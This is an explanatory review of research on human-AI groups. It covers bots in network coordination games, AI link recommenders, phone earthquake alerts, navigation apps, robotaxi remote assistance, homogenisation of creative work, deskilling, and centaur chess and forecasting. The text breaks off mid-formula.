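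Solvers connected in a line did better than those in a fully connected network when they only copied each other, but worse when they only collaborated. Copying also raised the average member's result but made the group's best solution worse than if everyone had worked separately. In a dense network, the solvers could get most of the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. The simulation shows that the conflicting findings can be reconciled, but it doesn't establish that this is why they conflict. It also suggests that a manager can learn little from the number of links without knowing what people use them for.

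### Three bots in a group of people

A group can also get stuck because every member is behaving sensibly. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether a few simple programs, or bots, could help. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 games, each played on a 20-node network with some hubs.

Each player chose green, orange or purple and could change at any time. The group had five minutes to reach a point where no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could see only their own colour and their neighbours'. They earned $2 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3 that shrank as the game went on.

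Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, are both green, and each has one orange and one purple neighbour. Whichever colour Ana picks, she will clash with exactly one person, so she has no reason to change, and neither does Ben. One of them has to make an apparently pointless move. If Ana turns orange, she clashes with her orange neighbour instead, and that person may have a free colour to switch to.

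In most of the games, three bots took the place of three people, and the researchers didn't tell the players. Every 1.5 seconds, roughly a human reaction time, each bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The bots occupied the three positions with the most links, the three with the fewest, or three chosen at random.

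The supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the results for every combination. Each cell below shows the share of 20 games that groups solved in time and the median time in seconds, with unsolved games counted as 300 seconds.

| Position of the bots | No randomness | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 60%, 171 s | 85%, 103 s | 50%, 298 s |
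| Fewest links | 50%, 267 s | 65%, 159 s | 70%, 71 s |
| Random | 45%, 300 s | 55%, 269 s | 50%, 297 s |

Groups of people alone solved 20 of their 30 games (67%), with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Placing bots with 10% randomness in the best-connected positions cut the median by 55.6%, to 103.1 seconds. These bots helped most on networks with few possible solutions. In seven of the nine combinations, groups with bots solved a smaller share of games than people did alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

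The successful combination, bots with a little randomness placed at the hubs, was the only one that differed significantly from people alone (p = 0.015). A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. The result meets that threshold only in an analysis that also adjusts for how many solutions each network had, which gave 0.005. The evidence that position matters, or that other arrangements can't help, is weaker. Bots with 30% randomness and few links produced an even lower median, 71 seconds, but six of their 20 games never finished, and chance could explain the difference from people alone.

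At the hubs, bots with 10% randomness seem to have helped by reducing both the number of clashes and the length of those that nobody could fix alone. Bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes but made those ones last longer, while bots with 30% randomness shortened them but created more clashes overall. The 10% bots also changed how people played. Players near the centre made more unexpected moves, players at the edge made fewer, and stubborn clashes became shorter even between people with no link to a bot.

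In other games, the researchers set three hubs to their colours in a complete solution. Groups with the 10% bots did about as well, although each bot knew only its neighbours' colours. The more random the bots were, the less people liked them, so a company that chose its software by user ratings might remove the randomness that made it useful.

Shirado and Christakis ran 20 more games in which labels showed players which neighbours were bots. The typical solving time was 153.4 seconds, compared with 103.1 without labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They concluded that the bots still helped, though 20 games are too few to rule out that telling people which neighbours are bots reduces the benefit.

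### An AI that recommends links

The bots in the colour game acted as members of the group, but an AI can also influence a group by changing who is linked to whom. This matters most when people have a reason not to cooperate. Suppose each player can give all their neighbours 10 cents each, at a cost of 5 cents per neighbour. If everyone has four neighbours and everyone pays, each player spends 20 cents and receives 40. But a player who keeps the 20 cents still receives 40 from the others, so everyone has a reason to stop paying.

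McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a "social planner" for a game of this kind using reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The planner was trained on simulated players and then recommended links for real players to make or break. The 208 people in its 13 groups played for money, and by the end they cooperated 77.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups whose links never changed.

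Earlier methods punished uncooperative people by separating them from those who cooperated. The planner instead moved them into small neighbourhoods where most people cooperated, which encouraged them to do the same. It learned this approach through practice rather than from a rule the researchers wrote.

The gap of about 35 percentage points doesn't measure the planner's skill alone, because any chance to change links might help people cooperate. McKee and colleagues therefore also tested the earlier separation strategies, with 384 people in 24 groups. A simpler system also worked in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020). Bots that knew only their local surroundings intervened when people chose partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. The final cooperation rates in the two studies are close, but the studies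 used different games, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

A system that controls the links between people can affect people it never contacts. In the game, the researchers chose cooperation as the goal, and everyone could benefit from it. On a social network, the owner might choose links that keep people online longer, and a user would see only the suggested contacts.

### Is the link between people and AI the weak point?

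Hemmatian and colleagues predict that a network of people and machines with an AI at its hub will agree faster but, on hard problems, may agree too soon. They present this as a conjecture that nobody has yet tested properly. An AI hub can read and pass on many more messages than a person can, so it has much the same effect as adding links. A human hub slows the group down but may notice something odd in a message.

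The colour game partly fits this conjecture, since bots placed at the hubs prolonged the worst clashes when they had no randomness. But hub bots with 10% randomness improved results, so an AI hub's behaviour may matter more than its speed. Hemmatian and colleagues allow for this, because they expect the problem only if designers don't deliberately add variety. A direct test would compare groups that have a person in the central position with groups that have an AI there.

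The second conjecture is that the link between people and AI limits what the whole group can do. It builds on a mathematical result about networks that have to work out a shared answer. Any division of the network into two parts has a capacity, which is the total information that the links between the parts can carry in a given time. If the answer depends on information from both parts, the group can't produce it faster than the division with the lowest capacity allows, however capable its members are.

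Suppose five AI agents can analyse 1,000 scans an hour, and a doctor can read 20 of their reports in that time. If every diagnosis needs something only she knows about the patient, the group can complete 20 an hour. A sixth agent won't help, though shorter reports might. But if the agents need her only to set a rule each morning, the link between her and the agents hardly limits them. The mathematical result is sound, but the claim that mixed groups usually depend on this link is a guess about how people will organise the work. Researchers could test it by varying how much information people and machines can exchange.

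### Phones that detect earthquakes

In the experiments described so far, people exchanged colours, guesses or money on a screen. A connected device can also measure the physical world and prompt people to act in it. Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones show the full cycle:

1. Sensing: a stationary phone detects sudden shaking with its accelerometer, the sensor that also turns the screen when someone tilts the phone. It sends a signal with its approximate location to a server.
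2. Inference: the server checks whether many phones in the area felt shaking at times that fit a spreading earthquake wave. If so, it estimates where the earthquake began and how strong it is.
3. Action: the system sends a quiet notice to phones where it expects weak shaking and a loud alarm to phones where it expects strong shaking.
4. Human response: people take cover. Afterwards they can report whether and when they felt the earthquake, and engineers use the reports to improve the system.

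The system can give a warning because phone signals travel much faster than earthquake waves. The waves that do most of the damage move at about 3.5 kilometres a second. If the alert goes out ten seconds after the earthquake starts, these waves have already travelled 35 kilometres, so people closer than that get no warning. Someone 100 kilometres away gets about 18 seconds (100/3.5 − 10).

Richard Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, reported on three years of operating a system that uses phones to detect earthquakes and warn people. The system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent about 18 million alerts a month, covering about 60 earthquakes, across 98 countries. Among people who gave feedback after an alert, 85% had felt shaking. The alert reached 36% before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. People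 who felt an earthquake may be more likely to give feedback, so the share of all recipients who felt shaking may be lower.

One phone is a poor earthquake detector because a knock on the table can also shake it. Combining phones works for the same reason that pooling independent judgments does: a hundred people in different houses rarely knock their tables within the same few seconds. The method fails when something other than an earthquake shakes many phones at once. By March 2024 the system had sent alerts for 1,279 events, three of which were false alarms. Thunderstorms caused two, and an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate together caused the third.

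The most serious failure came from the inference step. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, the system estimated its magnitude at only 4.5 to 4.9. According to a BBC report in July 2025, it sent 469 of the loud alarms, although about ten million people were close enough to receive one. The phones had detected the earthquake and the alert channel worked, but the system's underestimate left most of those people without a loud alarm to respond to. Google later changed the algorithm and reran it on the recorded data, and the new version would have sent about ten million loud alarms.

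### When good advice makes traffic worse

An earthquake alert doesn't change the earthquake, however many people follow it. Traffic advice is different because drivers who follow it become part of the traffic. A standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads to the same place. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. If that share is x, the average journey in minutes is:

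(1 − x) × 60 + x × 60x = 60(1 − x + x²)

If half the drivers take each road, Road B takes 30 minutes, Road A takes 60 and the average is 45, the lowest possible for any split. If every driver then gets an app that accurately recommends the faster road, drivers on Road A switch to B and keep switching as long as B takes less than an hour. Eventually everyone is on Road B and the journey takes 60 minutes, 15 minutes longer than the earlier average, even though every recommendation was correct for the driver who received it.

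The app ignores the delay each driver causes for the others. With 1,000 drivers, each extra car on Road B adds 0.06 minutes to the journey of every car there. When 500 drivers are on B, one more driver saves 30 minutes but delays the others by a total of 30 minutes. When 800 are on B, one more saves 12 minutes but delays the others by a total of 48.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, drivers who each choose their own fastest route take at most 4/3 as long on average as they would under the best possible plan. The example above reaches that limit, since 60/45 is 4/3. The limit can be higher when a road gets much slower as it approaches capacity, as real roads do.

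An app could recommend the even split, but half its users would then spend 60 minutes on a journey that the others finish in 30. It could alternate users between the roads so that each averaged 45 minutes over many days, but a rival app could still attract them by showing them the faster road every day. A toll on Road B that drivers considered equal to 30 minutes of travel would remove the reason to switch, because it would offset the time saved on that road at an even split.

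Evidence on real navigation apps is less clear than the example, partly because drivers without an app don't start from the best possible split. Cornacchia, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *How Routing Strategies Impact Urban Emissions*, simulated city traffic using routes from commercial and open mapping services. Carbon dioxide emissions were highest when all drivers or none followed an app's advice. They were lower when about half did and the other drivers' routes included some randomness. This suggests that apps help until too many people follow them, and that a little randomness can help in traffic as it did in the colour game. However, the study simulated emissions and did not measure how journey times changed after an app arrived.

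Navigation apps also cause problems for people who don't use them. In December 2017 The New York Times reported that Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, planned to close 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them.

Devices in cars can also change how drivers treat one another. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023) in which pairs of people drove robotic vehicles by remote control and repeatedly had to decide who would give way. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. Automatic steering worked as intended for each driver, but it removed the need to reach an understanding with the other driver. It stopped pairs from learning to take turns, and the effect lasted after the researchers switched it off.

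### Robotaxis that all ask for help at once

Waymo's driverless taxis can send questions to remote workers, such as which way to go when traffic cones block a lane. The worker answers or suggests a path, and the car's software keeps control of the driving. This is a form of deferral. One worker can serve many cars as long as the cars need help at different times.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service that evening. Waymo gave its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars can treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that this was safe. The power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers, which added to congestion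 on already overloaded streets.

Waymo also said that its cars got through more than 7,000 unlit traffic lights that day. The figure shows that most of the fleet did not simply stop working, but it includes only successes, so it can't show how often cars got stuck.

A hypothetical example shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask about once an hour at unrelated times, about 17 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If a power cut makes 200 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits about five minutes, perhaps with other traffic behind it. The monthly average would barely change, so a company that based its staffing on that average would not anticipate the backlog.

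In cases like this, the link between people and machines does limit the whole system. Faster cars or better sensors would not have shortened the queue, and more workers would have helped only if they were already on duty. But most of the cars' requests were much the same, and one person who knew about the power cut could have answered them all at once. Waymo said it would do something similar by giving the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that cars could cross unlit junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. That should prevent such a queue, but if the shared information is wrong, many cars could make the same mistake before a person sees any of them.

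## Does shared use of AI make groups less varied or people less skilled?

Shared use of AI often makes a group's work less varied, even when it improves what each member produces. Whether it also makes people less skilled is less certain. Students who rely on a chatbot for answers can learn less. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already have comes mainly from one study of doctors, and a later study found no such loss.

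Using AI can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. Suppose fifty writers each pick a plot at random from 100 equally likely ones. Some pick the same plot, so together they use about 40 (100 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) = 39.5). If they instead all ask an AI model, it suggests to each writer one of ten plots, all better than most writers would have chosen. Every story may improve, but the group now uses at most ten plots. The writers don't notice, because each sees only their own suggestion. The loss of variety matters because members who think alike tend to make the same mistakes and get stuck in the same places.

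### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran the first clear experiment on whether shared use of AI makes a group's work less varied. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

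To measure similarity, software turned each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers then calculated how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. The table compares the two AI groups with the writers who had no AI:

| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (such as suitability for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
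| Similarity to the group's other stories | +10.7% of the range | +8.9% of the range |

The range in the last row is the gap between the highest and lowest similarity scores among stories written without AI. The increase in similarity is modest, but it came from only a few sentences of advice at the start. Stories in the AI groups were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than stories by unaided writers, so the writers seem to have anchored on the suggestions. People who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained most from the AI, and those who had scored high gained almost nothing.

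Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories. The dilemma may be weaker in a real market. A publisher who receives fifty similar manuscripts probably values each one less, which gives writers a reason to depart from the AI's suggestions.

Later studies have mostly found that people working with AI produce less varied ideas than people without it. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons, with 1,017 participants in all, and found an average difference of g = −0.86, with an interval from −1.33 to −0.40. Leaving out one unusual result reduced the difference to −0.66. These are fairly large effects, but they come from only four studies. In one brainstorming experiment, described in Axios' *Study* (2025), people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and 94% of the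 ideas from those who used ChatGPT had overlapping concepts.

The pattern may extend beyond short laboratory tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million research papers that linked AI use to gains for individual scientists and a narrower range of research overall. The analysis covers older kinds of machine learning as well as language models. It can't show that AI caused the narrowing, since scientists may use AI most in fields that already have plenty of data.

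### A human partner or an AI partner?

Doshi and Hauser compared AI help with no help. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. They randomly assigned 208 people, 136 to work in human pairs and 72 to work with GPT-4o. The partners took turns writing stories and thinking of unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a brick (the alternate uses task).

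The researchers told McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, that the human pairs produced about 10 uses per object and the human-AI pairs about 12. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, and the people's were three. The human-AI pairs seemed more original at first, but not once the researchers accounted for the extra length.

The human pairs' ideas also differed more from one another, and their lead grew as they kept working. The difference remained when the researchers left out the partner's ideas and looked only at each person's own, which suggests that it didn't arise only because two people have more experience to draw on than one. Lai suggested, as one possible interpretation, that people were less engaged when working with the AI. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment can't show whether the AI made people less original or a human partner made them more so.

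An AI can still do well when each piece of work is judged separately. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) reports that pairs of AI agents beat 102 human pairs. But a judge who scores one solution at a time cannot notice that a model gives much the same solution to everyone.

Having writers use different companies' models may not restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one about time as a river and a smaller one about time as a weaver. The models probably resemble one another partly because developers train them on much of the same text.

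### A mixed network that became more varied

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, found a case where mixing people and AI increased variety. They built three networks, each a grid of 25 positions, and ran them for 25 rounds. Each round, a new person or GPT-4o filled each position, chose a story from the neighbouring positions and added details and ideas to it. All three networks began with the same story, in which a man called John can't find his key because his cat is playing with it indoors.

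One network had only people and another only AI. The third was meant to be half people and half AI, though the reported totals imply that people made 254 of its 625 contributions, or about 41%. The researchers measured variety by how little the stories' distinctive words overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI-only network averaged 0.88, the mixed network 0.86 and the human-only network 0.82. But between the first rounds and the last, variety fell by 0.034 in the AI-only network and rose by 0.098 in the mixed network, which finished highest.

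The network without AI was the least varied on average, but Doshi and Hauser found more variety among unaided writers. The starting point explains much of the difference. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers began with a blank page, whereas everyone in the networks began with John and his key. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key to the end, so their stories stayed alike. GPT-4o dropped these details and invented new ones, but over time it kept returning to themes such as dreams and outer space. Shiiku and colleagues think the mixed network became more varied because people preserved parts of the old stories while the AI added new material.

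The instructions may matter too. Gaubert and colleagues used a similar grid for opinions about red meat, and their mixed network ended with the least disagreement. They asked participants to write what the group would probably agree on, while Shiiku and colleagues asked for participants' own ideas.

The storytelling result needs to be replicated, because the totals imply that there was only one network of each kind. A measure based on words can also count two versions of the same plot as different. Raters did not find the mixed network's stories more creative, giving them an average of 2.3 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the human-only network's and 3.6 for the AI-only network's.

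### Do people lose skills they already have?

People could become less able to work without AI even if their group stays just as varied, so loss of skill needs separate evidence. The most discussed study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use software that marks likely growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

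Other explanations remain, because the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the patients may have changed, or that detection may vary with the season. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed to the workload. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have become less attentive without the markings rather than forgotten how to recognise a growth.

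A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
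|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. Their later rate was 36.3%, but the apparent lasting gain largely disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctors had performed the procedures. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates each performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

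After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' estimated odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times the original odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The two intervals overlap and the studies counted different things, so they don't flatly contradict each other. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with the AI than without it. They may hardly have relied on it, which would have given them little reason to lose skill. The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either.

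Evidence from brain activity is harder to interpret. In a study of essay writing, people using a chatbot showed the least connectivity between brain regions. But Kosmyna, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good, since it can mean someone is thinking inefficiently or feels overwhelmed (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*).

### Do people learn less in the first place?

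Randomised evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, to practise mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutoring version of it, or only their books and notes. The tutoring version avoided giving the answer and gave hints that teachers had helped to prepare.

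During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, probably because many had asked it for answers, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning, and a school that looked only at them would have judged both chatbots successful. The students hadn't lost a skill, since they were learning the material for the first time. But if a profession trains beginners this way, it could eventually have fewer people able to check an AI's work, even if its experienced members keep their skills.

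### Fewer public answers

People also learn from answers that others have left in public. On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions, and other users answer them and vote on the answers. Developers have trained language models on this material. Someone who asks a chatbot instead may get help sooner, but leaves nothing for others to read or correct.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the comparison sites. The researchers consider this a lower bound on ChatGPT's effect, presumably because some people on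 those sites used it too.

Experienced users also posted less, and the average quality of posts, judged by users' votes, didn't change significantly. This suggests that chatbots replaced more than repetitive beginners' questions, whose loss would matter little. Posting fell most for the most popular programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training material.

Later models may then have less to learn from, especially about software released after the decline began. Model developers have other sources, including official documentation, published code and their own users' conversations, and a model can test some answers by running the code. But each company owns the conversations it collects, so knowledge that was once public becomes private.

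Models' own output can't fully replace human answers. Suppose one in 1,000 training examples describes a rare fault, and a model reproduces it at the same rate. If the model writes 1,000 new examples, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the fault (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In that case, a later model trained only on those examples would never learn about it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found this kind of loss, called model collapse, when they trained successive models on earlier models' output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers can avoid it by adding the new text to the original human data instead of replacing that data. This preserves old knowledge but doesn't supply answers that people have stopped writing.

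### Remedies tested so far

The tutoring chatbot is the best-tested remedy for poor learning. It removed the harm to exam results, but students who used it did no better than those who studied without AI. Delaying the use of AI may also help. Science News' *Is AI bad for critical thinking?* describes a small study in which people's critical thinking improved when they worked on part of the problem themselves before turning to a chatbot.

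Asking people to think first should also protect variety. If the fifty writers chose their own plots and used AI only to improve the prose, they would keep all 40 plots. But this works only if the AI doesn't change the plots. In an experiment with 486 people, *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared several ways of using a language model to find new uses for car sensors. When the model took the lead in refining people's ideas, the ideas got better but became less varied, and people felt less ownership of them.

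Another approach is to vary the AI's suggestions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI different personas can make people's ideas less alike. This is easy to do, but the personas all come from one model and may share its tendencies. Combining models from different companies helped in the word-guessing game described earlier, but only about a third as much as adding people did.

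Groups can also limit how much their members copy. Hemmatian and colleagues cite research in which people kept more variety by adopting only part of a neighbour's solution. In the invented example, if 25 of the fifty writers ignored the AI, the group would have about 31 plots instead of ten (22 from the independent writers and 9 from the others, assuming no overlap). *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collective diversity covered only a few fixed combinations of AI agents, tasks and users. These remedies therefore remain hard to rank.

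No remedy for the shrinking of public knowledge sites has been comparably tested. The most useful clue comes from Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), who found that activity fell on Stack Overflow but not in programmers' communities on Reddit. They suggest that social ties gave people on Reddit a reason to keep talking. Some sites have sold AI companies access to their archives, but this gives volunteers little reason to write new answers unless they share in the payment.

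## Do people still add anything when the AI is better at the task?

People can still improve the answers of an AI that outperforms them if they make different mistakes from it and someone gives their judgment the right weight, which may be small. In practice, combining the two often goes wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with generative AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone. There are also reasons other than accuracy to involve people. Chess players have some of the longest experience of working with machines that outplay them.

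### Amateurs who beat grandmasters

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players could consult a computer during the game. He wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he hoped people and machines playing together would produce the best chess ever seen. Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments allowed players any help at all. Players called a human-computer team a centaur.

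Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first freestyle tournament with three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a strong colleague, by 2.5 points to 1.5. Some grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points above them. Without a computer, a player facing that gap can expect about 0.3% of the points under the usual rating formula. Computing power alone wasn't enough to win, since two special-purpose machines with 16 and 32 processors failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

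The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005):

1. They picked a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or because their chess programs agreed on them.
2. Each of them explored different candidates on the computers.
3. When one found a strong continuation, they studied it together and compared how the programs rated it.

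The amateurs had also learned how each program judged different kinds of position. Programs of the time looked a limited number of moves ahead and could miss a threat just beyond that limit. In the one game they won in the final, the amateurs chose an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of online games. Later in the game, they rejected the move that almost all their programs ranked first, because they thought another move would force Dobrov to misplace his queen.

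The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a worse process. The 2005 final is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The amateurs drew three of its four games and admitted they had probably been losing at one point in an earlier match. Their ratings also understate their relevant skill, because ratings measure how well people play without computers.

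Later results were mixed. A team running one of the special-purpose machines won the second event, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, although *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) says that centaurs consistently took first place. At the sixth, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first of 112 entrants in the main event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). A centaur team then won the final, with three more centaurs half a point behind. The winning team's leader had written the chess program Rybka, so he knew unusually well how it played, as Nickel notes in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

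*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) used a later program to check 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's moves, but slightly fewer than half of the performances with the lowest average error. They may have found the best move more often but made larger mistakes when they missed it.

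Chess programs have improved greatly since then. If a program already finds the best move in 99 positions out of 100, a player who overrides it in ten of them can improve at most one of those moves and may spoil the other nine. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, make a similar argument and expect people to contribute instead by setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. They cite a 2023 study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, which found that ordinary chess skill predicted results less well once players had strong programs, while skill at selecting and tuning the programs began to matter.

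Choosing tools may not remain a human job either. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a program now decides which chess program to follow in each position, a choice centaur players used to make. But in 2018, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* called the centaur the strongest player on the planet. A match between centaurs and the best current programs would be better evidence than either opinion.

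Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation helps explain why a weaker partner's good ideas are hard to use. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. The team played 1,000 games against another program, scoring 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, they averaged 0.40 and 0.35 alone. The team averaged up to 0.50 with a strong chess program as manager, and 0.54 with a manager trained to recognise which partner did better in which positions.

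When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither kind of manager could improve on Leela alone. An "oracle" that played out each option against the actual opponent still gained from Maia's moves, though it used them sparingly. This shows that Maia sometimes had the better move, but it doesn't show that a real manager could have identified it, because a real manager can't see how the opponent will reply.

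### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

People have less obvious reason to defer to AI in business forecasting, because nobody can calculate the right answer. In the working paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The projects were still collecting money and had started after the models' training data ended, so nobody could look up the answer. The people and the models worked from the same anonymous summaries, each about 500 words long.

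Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and its ranking was based on each project's number of wins. The 346 managers made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into one ranking. The three people the paper calls investors were current or recent business-school students with professional experience in fields such as investment banking or consulting. They ranked all 30 projects on camera, without computers.

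| | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |
| Gemini and the best investor combined | 0.67 | not given |

A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, and guessing would average 0. By another measure in the paper, the best investor ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly. The best investor's ranking combined with Gemini's was less accurate than Gemini's alone. Csaszar told Tech Times (2026), "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases." He and his colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a final human check makes a much better machine's forecast worse.

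That conclusion is too general for the evidence. With only 30 projects, even Gemini's lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Nobody could have known beforehand that Gemini would be the best model, either. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, without human forecasters, the models' ranking had a correlation of only about 0.54 with their ranking in the first test. Combining the three best models also gave a score of about 0.69, lower than Gemini's alone, so adding people wasn't the only thing that lowered the score.

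The managers were also much better at picking the biggest winners. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. An investment fund may care more about finding a few big winners than about ordering the rest. But one project raised more than a third of all the money, so these percentages depend heavily on who happened to spot it.

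### How much weight should the weaker judge get?

The combined forecast gave Gemini and the investor equal weight, which makes sense only for judges of similar accuracy. Suppose an AI and a person estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero and are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 for the AI and 10 for the person. If the person's estimate gets a weight of w and the AI's gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is:

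variance = (1 − w)² × 25 + w² × 100

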